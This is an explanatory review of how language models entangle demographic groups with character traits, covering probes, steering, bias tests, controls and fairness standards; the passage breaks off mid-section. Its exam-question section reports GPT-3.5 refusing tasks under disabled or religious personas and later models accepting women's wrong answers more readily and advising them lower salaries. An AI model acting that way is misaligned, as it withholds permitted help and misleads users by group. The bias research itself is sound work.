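# Entanglement of demographic concepts and character traits in language models

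## What it means for a group and a trait to be entangled

Large language models learn to continue text by training on a large amount of human writing, much of it about people. They therefore acquire concepts of social groups, such as women, the elderly or Black Americans, and of character traits, such as warmth, competence or carelessness. A *demographic concept* is a model's internal representation of a social group or attribute (gender, race, age, class), and a *trait* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way. *Entanglement* means that changing one concept inside the model also changes another that the person making the change wanted to hold fixed. This matters because researchers use models to stand in for survey respondents, and companies build assistants that store information about who their users are. In both uses, mentioning a group can introduce personality traits that nobody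 specified.

An instruction to answer as an elderly woman specifies only an age and a gender. Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested the effect of specifying age on 17 models that take both images and text. The models rated 900 photographs for pleasantness and described the emotion each one evoked, under instructions that differed only in the age of the viewer. Changing the viewer from a young adult to an older one raised the share of descriptions with language about memory from 3.7% to 31.8%. Language about vulnerability roughly doubled, and 16 of the 17 models rated the photographs less pleasant on average. But real viewers aged 60 and over rated the pleasant photographs about 0.3 points higher than younger viewers did on a seven-point scale, although only 25 of the older viewers rated pleasantness. An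 instruction to imagine being "a retired person", with no age given, affected the models' responses to largely the same photographs, which suggests that the models respond to a later-life role that they associate with a particular mood.

The traits a language model associates with "elderly" probably depend on gender. Stanford (2025) summarises research in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote résumés that made hypothetical women younger and less experienced than men, and rated older men higher based on the same initial information. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* adds that the pattern appeared even in sales and service, where women tend to be older than their male colleagues. Testing "elderly" and "woman" separately could therefore miss the effect of combining them.

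Part of the reason is that a *cue*, meaning any piece of text that signals a group, can signal more than membership in it. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that an explicit label may pull a model towards text about the group, such as a blog post on race or gender, as well as text by its members. Names are subtler cues, but Americans tend to associate names common among African Americans with lower social status and a criminal record.

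### Three places a group can occupy

The elderly woman could be the character the model plays, the user, or someone in the text. Researchers have found stereotyped responses in all three experimental situations.

The usual tool for the model's own persona is the *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a member of a group or as a described person. In an example from Penn State, a chatbot playing a 50-year-old African American woman brought up gospel music, tough love and natural hair care.

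The user's group can affect answers without any role-play. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took real conversations between people and chatbots and appended a new question, such as whether a symptom warrants seeing a doctor. The right answer did not depend on who was asking, but Llama 3 and Qwen3, two openly available models, answered differently for women and men, and for Black and White users, on more than half the questions in some subject areas. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, so the result does not isolate the effect of dialect or phrasing, but it does show that a model's answers can vary with the user's group even when the final question does not mention that group.

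In the résumé example, the person is described in the text. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) gives another example of this kind, in which a model classifies investors as risk-averse more often the older they are. This association agrees with research on people, but it still counts as entanglement, which does not require the association to be false.

A result for one of these places need not hold for another. When Ridoy and colleagues assigned the older persona in the first person, models rated the photographs as less emotionally arousing in every format tried. When they asked in the third person how an adult over 60 would feel, only two of six models gave lower arousal ratings, although the drop in pleasantness remained. The third-person prompt changed several things at once, so the cause is unclear. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues,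 2025) compared "You are a Hispanic woman" with "Think of a Hispanic woman" and with a short mock interview that disclosed the same facts, and found less stereotyping with the interview. Results can also differ between models within one place. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) stored user profiles in a model's memory and then tested its emotional understanding. An older user's profile raised the score of Mistral Large V2 and lowered that of a DeepSeek model.

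It is less certain how far the difference extends into models' internal representations. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models keep facts about different people in separate internal "slots", with no special treatment for facts about the user or the assistant. Even with separate slots, a detector meant to identify the user's class could instead respond to wealth mentioned anywhere in the text. To prevent this, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, wrote training sentences in which a poor user mentions a rich neighbour.

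### Activations, directions and the basic tools

A transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. A token's list at a given layer is called its *activation*. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the models that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, has 24 layers, and each activation contains 2,880 numbers.

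Most work on this subject assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a *direction*, a vector in activation space along which the concept becomes stronger or weaker. Researchers usually compute a gender direction by averaging the activations over sentences about women and subtracting the average over matching sentences about men. The assumption fails for some concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a model represents nonlinearly, for which this subtraction yields a vector that does not steer the output.

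A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict an attribute, such as the user's gender, from activations. It reads the activations without changing them. In *steering*, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + λv while the model runs, where v is the direction and λ sets the strength. *Ablation* removes a direction or feature to see what depended on it. For a direction v of length 1, it replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which has no component along v. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) apply both kinds of operation to gender in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*.

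A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Each component is a *sparse autoencoder feature*, and many respond to a theme that a person can name. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used these features to compare a model speaking as its usual assistant self, as an assigned persona, and as a character in a story. The personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, which the story characters lacked. This internal difference gives some reason to expect that a persona and a described person will behave differently.

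The geometric approach predates chatbots. Researchers used it on word embeddings, which gave each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it, and so absorbed gender and racial stereotypes. To remove gender bias, they found the direction that separates "he" from "she" and subtracted it from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that this mostly hid the bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other stereotypically female occupations, and a classifier could still recover which words had originally been closer to which pronoun. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite this result as a warning for language models, whose associations also reflect their training text.

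### How a change of group moves a trait

Suppose that a trait probe reads an activation as w·h + b, where w holds one weight for each entry of h and b is a constant. A researcher steers along a group direction v. The new reading is

w·(h + λv) + b = (w·h + b) + λ(w·v).

The trait reading changes by λ(w·v), regardless of the initial activation. If w and v both have length 1, then w·v is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in the same direction. With a cosine of 0.3 and λ = 4, the trait reading rises by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, although the researcher meant to change only the group. This is an *off-target effect*, a change that steering causes in something it was not meant to alter.

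A cosine of 0.3 is far from chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) puts the standard deviation for two random directions at 0.016 to 0.020, so 0.3 lies at least 15 standard deviations out. Whether a shift of 1.2 matters depends on how widely the trait reading varies over ordinary text. The two vectors being compared must come from the same layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report &amp; Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that most steering directions had a cosine of only about 0.5 with their counterparts two layers away, and close to the random level with those eight layers away.

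The formula is exact at the layer where the researcher adds v, but the model produces its answer many layers later. The layers in between are nonlinear. They rescale the activation and pass it through functions that respond to some values and suppress others. An added group vector can therefore trigger components that strengthen or weaken the trait in the activation. As a result, the output can show a changed personality even when the cosine at the steering layer is zero, or no visible change when it is 0.3.

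In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along directions for dozens of behaviours, such as concision or thoroughness, and scored each output on 67 behaviours. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric, whereas the cosine is the same in either order. In Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, steering towards thoroughness increased the disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure of uncertainty reduced thoroughness.

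They fitted a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the steering layer, then computed w·(Wv) in place of w·v. For steering directions outside the fitting data, this raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects from 0.25–0.34 to 0.35–0.39, depending on the model. Repeated measurements correlated with each other at 0.83 or higher, so most of the predictable variation remained unexplained. The directions represented assistant behaviours, not social groups, but there is no obvious reason to expect the side effects of group directions to be easier to predict.

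### Encoded, used, inseparable

A statement such as "this model associates old age with frailty" can make three claims of increasing strength.

In the weakest sense, the model **encodes** the association, so that text about older people moves its activations along the frailty direction even when the text gives no hint of frailty. A probe can provide evidence for this if it detects more than the wording of the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows how easily that condition fails. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg trained classifiers on the same conversations using only counts of words and letter sequences, and they did about as well. Both methods scored 0.98 for age, and for gender the classifiers scored 0.92 and the probes 0.94. GPT-3.5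 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording displayed the attribute by design. Llama may still represent its users' attributes, but high probe accuracy on such text cannot establish that it does.

A better design trains the probe on one kind of text and tests it on another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained theirs on users who stated their gender, then applied it to users who mentioned only an occupation. For Qwen3 14B, the probe's gender reading had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in each occupation. A classifier that only counted words, trained on statements like "I'm a woman", would have little basis for inferring gender from "I'm a nurse".

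The next claim is that the model **uses** the association, meaning that its answers depend on it. Testing this requires an intervention, because activations can contain information that no later layer uses. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered models along a race direction, the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from shifted between Nigeria and France, which shows that a group direction can change an output. To show that a stereotype does so in normal operation, a researcher would ablate the trait component that the group cue produces and check that the gap between groups in the model's answers shrinks. Purely behavioural results, such as those of Kearney and colleagues, show that the group affects the answer but don't identify the internal process responsible.

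The strongest claim is that group and trait are **inseparable**, meaning that the association can't be removed without also damaging the model's representation of the group. The formula doesn't support this at a single layer. Subtracting the trait component from the group direction, v − (w·v)w, brings the trait shift to zero, and at a cosine of 0.3 the corrected vector still moves the activation 91% as far along v as before. Any inseparability would have to come from trait information spread over other directions, as in the word embeddings, or from later layers that rebuild the association. If one removal method fails, that counts only against that method, so supporting the claim would require scoring several different methods on both the stereotype and recognition of the group, and finding that every method that weakens the first also harms the second. A single method that weakens only the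 stereotype would refute the claim.

Most published removal results are less direct evidence about entanglement than they seem. Cyberey and colleagues asked eight models to name the gender indicated in a sentence and measured how strongly each favoured "female" or "male". Ablating the gender direction lowered this score in all eight, from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. But about half the sentences kept words that state the gender, and a model should strongly favour the correct answer on those. A score near zero therefore suggests that the intervention removed recognition of gender along with the stereotype. Distinguishing these two effects requires separate scores for sentences that state the gender and sentences that only hint at it.

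## Choosing the groups, the cues and the standard of comparison

A researcher has to plan separate scores for stated and hinted gender before running any prompts. The researcher also has to decide beforehand which groups to compare, which cue will signal them, which traits to measure, which control prompts to add, and what would count as an unbiased answer. All of these choices limit what a test can show.

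### The groups

The comparison group matters as much as the group of interest. In *MIST*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to assign flattering and unflattering words to one of two groups. Scores ran from −1 to +1, and were positive when the flattering words went to the group labelled advantaged. For race, the researchers compared "American" names such as Ethan and Olivia with African, Asian, Spanish-speaking and Arab names, which mixes race with nationality. They labelled both women and slim people advantaged, so favouring men lowered the overall average while favouring slim people raised it.

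Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on competence words had a standard deviation of 0.93, close to the maximum on this scale. This means that in most trials the model gave nearly all the flattering words to one group and nearly all the unflattering ones to the other. The scores still averaged −0.006 because biases in opposite directions cancelled out. The direction either differed between pairs of groups or depended on the particular words, and a separate score for each pair would help to tell which.

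Comparing only two groups can also miss the largest effect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found strong differences between non-binary users and men or women on six of eight tasks. The study varied one attribute at a time, so it could not detect a stereotype specific to, say, older women. Its three genders, four racial groups and three age bands made ten personas, and crossing them would have made 36. It is probably more practical to test a few combinations where there is prior reason to expect an effect.

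### Whether different cues measure the same thing

Researchers often signal a group with a single cue and report the result as a finding about the group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested whether that is justified. (Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure.) They took questions about medical care, salaries and the law from the collection by Kearney and colleagues and expanded them to 14,440 prompts. They then signalled that the user was Black or White in four ways:

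- a first name, in a line of text imitating the model's memory of the user
- an explicit statement in the same place, such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- for Black users only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English, which a native speaker checked.

This produced 14.8 million prompts, which they gave to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. For each question they subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one, then correlated these changes across questions. If two cues were interchangeable, the correlation between their changes would be close to 1.

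| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, different collections of conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other types of cue | 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, all pairs of different cue types | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

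The pattern of changes depended much more on how the prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. The models may still have responded to race, because every name prompt adds a memory line and every conversation adds length. These additions can shift answers in the same way for every group, which would raise the 0.98.

The gap between groups is a more direct measure, and it was unstable too. Tonneau and colleagues calculated the ratio of Black to White outcomes for each cue in nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same happened for gender in eight of nine. An audit with one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. But many of the gaps are small. The largest dialect gaps, in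 OLMo2, had ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92. With this many prompts, even a difference of a percent or so can be statistically reliable.

Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between six cues across seven models. This doesn't contradict Tonneau and colleagues, who correlated the changes that a cue produced, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. The two studies agree on gaps between groups. Weeber and colleagues looked for significant gaps in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found one when a name appeared in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), nine with real conversation histories, and 20 when users stated their group outright.

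The results differ partly because models often fail to infer the group from some cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, Llama-3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified over 99% of Black users from explicit statements, but only 10–15% from dialect, 5–36% from names and under 2% from conversations. These figures cover only the models' stated guesses, and their activations may contain more information about race. Cues also carry other information, such as grammar and formality in dialect and topics in conversations. OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its answers showed the largest dialect gaps, so it was probably responding to the form of the language.

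Both studies measured advice rather than traits, but a trait test with a single cue has the same weakness. An explicit statement of the group better tests whether the group concept itself evokes a trait, because little else in the prompt changes. Names, dialect and conversations are closer to what a deployed model receives as input. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues and reporting each result and the range instead of a pooled average.

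### Warmth, competence and what they leave out

Studies usually start from the Stereotype Content Model when choosing traits. The model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, rates the stereotype of a group on warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly or hostile the group's intentions seem, and competence is its perceived ability to act on them. Dividing each rating into high and low gives four quadrants. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) summarises survey research that connects these quadrants to emotions and behaviour. For example, people tend to feel contempt for groups they see as cold and incompetent, and such groups are more often harassed and neglected.

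The model suits work on entanglement because many stereotypes combine positive and negative traits. Americans typically rate older people as warm but not very competent, and these two judgments would largely cancel out on a single scale from negative to positive. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) chose the model over its rivals because it is simple and has long been used in research on how people perceive one another. Psychologists have also published word lists and human ratings for both warmth and competence, and a researcher can train a separate probe for each.

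Ostrow and Lopez asked 97 people and three models widely used in August 2024 to rate seven gender and sexuality groups on words such as "sincere" and "capable". GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave higher ratings overall than people did but placed the groups in much the same relative positions, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed a different pattern. The researchers asked the models how society views each group, so a model could reproduce the human pattern by knowing the stereotype without applying it to anyone. All the words were positive, partly because models often refused to rate groups on negative ones.

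Warmth and competence alone leave out much of what stereotypes contain. Warmth combines sociability with morality, and scores on the two can differ. In the word-assignment test by Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.415 on sociability and −0.012 on morality. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it takes about 14 dimensions, including health, appearance, social status and deviance, to cover 80–95% of the stereotypes that people volunteer about prominent groups. It also distinguishes a group's rating on a dimension from how often that dimension comes up. For example, nurses and doctors get similar warmth ratings, but people describing them freely mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors.

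Neither scale would record the language about memory that Ridoy and colleagues found in responses for older viewers, or the word "confused", which Ostrow and Lopez found when they asked for free descriptions of non-binary and bisexual people. A test should therefore include at least one open-ended question and also measure any specific trait the tester suspects, such as carelessness.

### Controls

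Suppose a model rates its own competence at 4.0 out of 5 with no persona and at 3.4 when told to answer as a 75-year-old. The numbers in this example are invented. The drop of 0.6 may have little to do with age.

A baseline rating, made without a persona, shows which group's rating moved. If a test includes only old and young personas, a gap between them could mean that the model rates the old lower or the young higher. But the baseline isn't necessarily neutral. When Tonneau and colleagues asked for the user's race on prompts with no cue, Llama-3.1 and OLMo2 answered "White" nearly every time. Comparing a Black persona with no persona may therefore be the same as comparing it with an implied White one.

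An irrelevant persona shows the effect of having any persona. If "someone who owns a green bicycle" scores 3.7, half of the drop is unrelated to being 75. Weeber and colleagues found this kind of effect when models judged who was at fault in Reddit disputes. Every kind of cue lowered accuracy relative to no cue, by up to seven percentage points.

Psychologists use the same control with people. *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment* (Cao and Banaji, 2016) used a timed sorting task to measure how strongly participants associated "Jonathan" with "doctor" and "Elizabeth" with "nurse". The average score was −0.43, where zero is neutral. It moved to −0.20 among participants who then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor, but also to −0.30 among those who learned only where the two had gone on holiday. More than half of the apparent correction therefore came from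 taking the test twice. An irrelevant detail can have associations of its own (a bicycle may suggest youth), so using several is safer.

Comparison with a contrasting group, here a 25-year-old, reveals any effect of merely mentioning the attribute. If the 25-year-old also scores 3.4, the model is reacting to the mention of an age. If the score is 3.7, the remaining 0.3 depends on which age the prompt gives. The two prompts must match in form. Tonneau and colleagues had no equivalent White dialect, so they used standard English for comparison. Their dialect gap may therefore partly reflect a reaction to non-standard English in general.

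Rewording a prompt shows whether a result depends on its exact wording. If the old–young gap is −0.3 in the original wording but ranges from −0.5 to +0.1 across five paraphrases, the evidence for an age effect is weak. Repeating the identical prompt measures random variation in the model's output. In repeated runs of GPT-5.2, Tonneau and colleagues found that answers varied 5 to 18 times more between cues than between runs.

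### Three standards for the same answer

Suppose that a model passes these checks and labels 90% of nurses as women. Whether that counts as bias depends on the standard.

Under equal treatment, the answer should be 50%. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), for instance, scores job recommendations by their distance from a uniform distribution. Wang and colleagues object that the correct answer to some questions depends on the group, such as whether someone is subject to the US military draft.

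Another standard is the actual workforce. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) compared the jobs that GPT-2 gave to men and women of different ethnicities with US labour statistics. Suppose that 87% of nurses are women. A common way to measure the distance from either standard is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)),

where P is the model's distribution, Q is the standard, and the sum runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the nurses,

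- against 50/50: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37
- against 87/13: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.87) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.13) = 0.0305 − 0.0262 ≈ 0.004.

The same answers are about 86 times as far from one standard as from the other. The divergence doesn't show whether a model overstates or understates the true share. A model that labelled 84% of nurses as women, which is too low, would also score about 0.004. Swapping P and Q changes the 50/50 result from 0.37 to 0.51, so a report has to state the order it used.

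*Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) applied this measure to five OpenAI models, and all five came closer to US labour statistics than to 50/50. GPT-4o's divergence from 50/50 was 90% larger than its divergence from the statistics. The prompt allowed only "male" or "female", so a model could not answer that the gender was unspecified. Bas treats the choice between the two standards as an ethical question, because equal shares can misdescribe the world and accurate ones can perpetuate its inequalities.

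Both standards compare totals, which can hide errors about individuals. If the text states that 870 of 1,000 nurses are women and 130 are men, and a model labels 900 of them as women, the divergence from the workforce is still 0.004. The model could have made as few as 30 errors, by labelling 30 men as women, or as many as 230, by labelling all 130 men as women and 100 women as men. To detect this, a researcher has to score each answer against the facts stated about that person. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) does so with two kinds of question. In the first, the text leaves the answer open, so the correct response is "unknown". In the second, the model should follow the answer given in the text, and the test checks whether wrong answers lean towards particular groups.

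For traits, the facts stated about a person are often the most practical standard. Censuses don't measure how warm or careless people are, and personality surveys rely mostly on people's descriptions of themselves. But a researcher can describe two employees, aged 30 and 70, with the same record of finished work and check whether the model rates them equally careful.

### Whether an accurate association can be a stereotype

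Some people would say a model that matches the workforce has learned a fact. The US Supreme Court divided over a similar point in *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), which Beeghly discusses in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* The law made it harder for unmarried American fathers than for mothers to pass citizenship to children born abroad. Justice Kennedy held that mothers' better opportunity to bond with a child was real and therefore not a stereotype. Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype can be true of many or even most people and still be an unacceptable basis for a law.

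The argument for using accurate associations is that they improve prediction. The psychologist Lee Jussim argues that beliefs about groups are often moderately to highly accurate. When nothing else is known about a person, ignoring a true base rate produces more errors than using it. In the nurse example, always guessing "woman" is right 87% of the time, while tossing a coin is right 50% of the time.

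One argument on the other side is that individuals are entitled to an equal chance whatever the averages for their groups. Cao and Banaji point out that American courts have rejected base rates as proof of guilt and that the European Union has banned insurance premiums based on gender. Another argument is that a true generalisation can convey a false explanation. The philosopher Sally Haslanger gives the example "women are submissive". Even where this is true on average, it suggests that women are submissive by nature and not because of their social position.

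Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, identifies the same mistaken inference from a frequency to a natural disposition, and also a confusion between two probabilities. Although 87% of nurses are women, a given woman is unlikely to be a nurse. If 2% of workers are nurses and half of all workers are women, the chance that a woman in the workforce is a nurse is 0.87 × 0.02 / 0.5, or about 3.5%. The 87% figure therefore doesn't justify a model's repeated casting of women as nurses.

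Beeghly concludes that the definition of a stereotype should not require falsity, since true and well-supported stereotypes can also contribute to oppression. That seems right for testing models, where the definition matters less than the question asked. In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) apply different standards to different questions. When they ask which group has the highest rate of something, they expect the model to answer according to the true statistic. When they ask which of several individuals is more likely to have done it, they expect no preference between groups. They prove that accuracy and fairness conflict when the same set of answers must satisfy both. The conflict largely disappears when each is tested with separate questions, and GPT-4o scored 75 out of 100 for accuracy on the factual questions and 97 for fairness on the others.

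The two sides still disagree about cases where little is known about a person. A base rate also remains informative when the evidence about a person is incomplete, such as when the text says that someone works on a hospital ward but does not give their job. Neither side has a reason to use the base rate once the text answers the question. For example, a model that answers "woman" is wrong if the text calls the nurse "he".

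## Testing with persona prompts

Researchers can use persona prompts to test whether a demographic group affects a model's answers on a task where it should make no difference. They write an instruction such as "You are a 75-year-old woman", followed by a question that has the same right answer for everybody. They change only the persona between runs, keeping the question, answer format and sampling settings the same. They repeat the test with several wordings, running each several times, and compare the averages with the usual controls: no persona, an irrelevant persona and a contrasting group.

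It helps to ask the model about its persona first, to check that the model has adopted it. If a model assigned the persona of a 75-year-old gives its age as 30, finding no difference in its other answers is not evidence about the effect of age.

### Exam questions

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of this kind. The researchers gave 24 sets of questions, in subjects from law to programming, to GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. The 19 personas covered race, gender, religion, disability and political affiliation. The researchers tried ten persona instructions and kept three that passed a check like the one above. Each score was an average of nine runs, three for each instruction. The baseline was the persona of "a human", which scored about the same as no persona.

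The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 showed large losses in accuracy. When prompted to answer as a physically disabled person, it was on average 33% less accurate than when prompted to answer as an able-bodied person (a fall from 60% to 40% would be a loss of this size), and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. With the persona of a religious person, it scored 69% lower on college chemistry than with the "human" persona. It showed no significant overall loss with the personas of a man, a woman or a Caucasian person. When the researchers asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the model's answer was no.

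GPT-4-Turbo did best of the four models, but it had a significant loss on at least one dataset for 42% of the personas. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a persona with no real effect could show a significant loss on one of the 24 datasets by chance.

In some errors, the model openly refused to answer, for example by writing that a physically disabled person could not do the calculation. Refusals made up 58% of errors for the disabled persona and 49% for the religious one, but under 11% for personas defined by race, gender or politics. The other errors were wrong answers, which are much harder to notice. To isolate these, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that the model had answered under both. On college mathematics, the model still scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

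The wording of the instructions limits what these results show. One required responses that "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and the other two also required strict fidelity to the role. A model following these instructions has to estimate what a disabled person knows, so the losses show what GPT-3.5 associated with disability when told to act on it. They are weaker evidence about prompts that merely mention a disability. The average loss for the disabled persona also varied with the instruction. It was 53% with one of them, compared with 40% across all three.

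The researchers also tried to remove the losses by adding a sentence to the prompt. Telling the model not to refuse, or not to make stereotypical assumptions, made little or no difference. Telling it to treat the persona as being as competent as any human even widened the gap between atheist and religious personas. Giving the persona relevant expertise did help, as with "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. This may be because the model used disability as evidence of low ability only when the prompt contained nothing more informative.

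Prompting has also had little success with reward models, which score a chatbot's draft answers during training. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven of them and found that they could systematically favour stereotyped answers, and that prompt instructions did not overcome this.

Newer chatbots have shown much less difference between personas on exam questions. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave 1,800 questions in 18 subjects to four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, with short instructions such as "You are a female." They made 720 comparisons between personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Five differences were significant at a 5% threshold, where chance alone could produce as many as 36. Only two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

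Some of this is probably progress since 2023, but the newer study left out disability and religion, where GPT-3.5 had its largest losses. GPT-3.5 had also shown relatively little difference by race and gender. Each comparison used only 100 questions, too few to detect a gap of two or three percentage points.

The same models showed clearer differences on other tasks. In one, a user who had given their sex asked whether their answer to an exam question was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong. In another, the user asked what salary to request at a job interview. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 were significant, and the models often suggested much lower salaries to women than to men. In both tasks, the demographic group described the user instead of the model's persona, so the change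 of task may not be the only cause of the clearer differences. Still, a model can pass a bias test based on exam questions and treat groups differently on other tasks.

### The format of the persona

Lutz and colleagues examined the effect of wording more systematically. They drew on a review of 47 earlier papers for three ways of assigning the role: directly ("You are..."), in the third person ("Think of...") and through a mock interview. They combined each with three ways of signalling the group, making nine formats: a label ("a Hispanic woman"), a survey-style category ("a person of gender 'female'"), and a title with a surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, played fifteen groups, one for each combination of five racial or ethnic categories and three genders. The models described themselves, wrote social media profiles and, for eight of the groups, answered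 100 questions from American opinion surveys.

For the two writing tasks, the researchers measured stereotyping mainly by counting "marked" words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). They also measured how varied the texts about each group were, how easily a classifier could tell the groups apart, and how often the model switched out of English. For the survey, they measured how far the model's distribution of answers was from that of real respondents from the same group.

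Many of the marked words name traits, although the prompts specified only race and gender. "Resilience" and "strength" were typical of Black personas, "warm" of Hispanic women, and "hospitality" of Middle Eastern men. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the most marked words and the least varied texts.

Interviews and surnames produced the fewest marked words in all five models. The prompt format also affected the language of the self-descriptions. With the prompt "Think of a Hispanic woman" and its equivalents for the other genders, Gemma 3 27B wrote 69.5% of them in a language other than English. When an interview gave the same label, it wrote all of them in English.

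The results with surnames may be good because the model recognised the group without applying the stereotype, or because it failed to recognise the group. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because models often miss the race that a name is supposed to signal, and Weeber and colleagues found that cues for the same group are not interchangeable. Lutz and colleagues report that some surnames common among Black Americans led to characters who lived in France. The survey results also fit this explanation. In OLMo 2 7B, the model closest to real respondents, an interview with an explicit label reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12, while an interview with a surname left it at 0.14.

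The interview with a label is therefore more informative, because it named the group openly and still reduced the stereotyped language and brought the opinions slightly closer to those of real people. This shows that at least part of the stereotype can vary while the group stays the same. Even with this format, however, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were further from the real distributions than random answers would have been. In 88% of cases Llama gave more than 99.9% of the probability to a single answer, and no real group agrees that closely.

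### Judgements, opinions and reactions to news

Exam questions can reveal an association between a demographic group and competence, but not much else. On questions without a single right answer, a persona might reasonably change the response, so the natural comparison is with the answers of real members of the group.

In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) compared three models with human annotators of known age and ethnicity, who had marked the words that supported their answers on a commonsense quiz and a set of film reviews. Giving a model the matching persona did not reliably bring it closer to those annotators. The twelve personas mostly agreed with one another, and their answers scored 0.84 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

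Personas had more effect when the models classified 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful. All the models exaggerated how hateful the posts were, but they tended to do so less when given the persona of a man, a White person, an atheist or someone right-wing. These personas were among the most accurate because they partly offset the exaggeration. Yang and colleagues did not measure traits, but a plausible reading is that the models associate these groups with being harder to offend. If so, a stereotype raised accuracy, and a researcher who looked only for drops in accuracy would have missed it.

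Even when a model gets each answer roughly right, its answers may not correlate with each other as real people's do. Williams, Weeber and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared persona prompts for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by each group. Each version answered every question 500 times.

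They first averaged each group's answers to each question. Then, for every pair of questions with ordered answers, they correlated these averages across the ten groups. The correlation is positive if, for instance, groups that attach more importance to religion also attach more to obedience. Finally, they measured how well the model's full set of correlations matched the human set.

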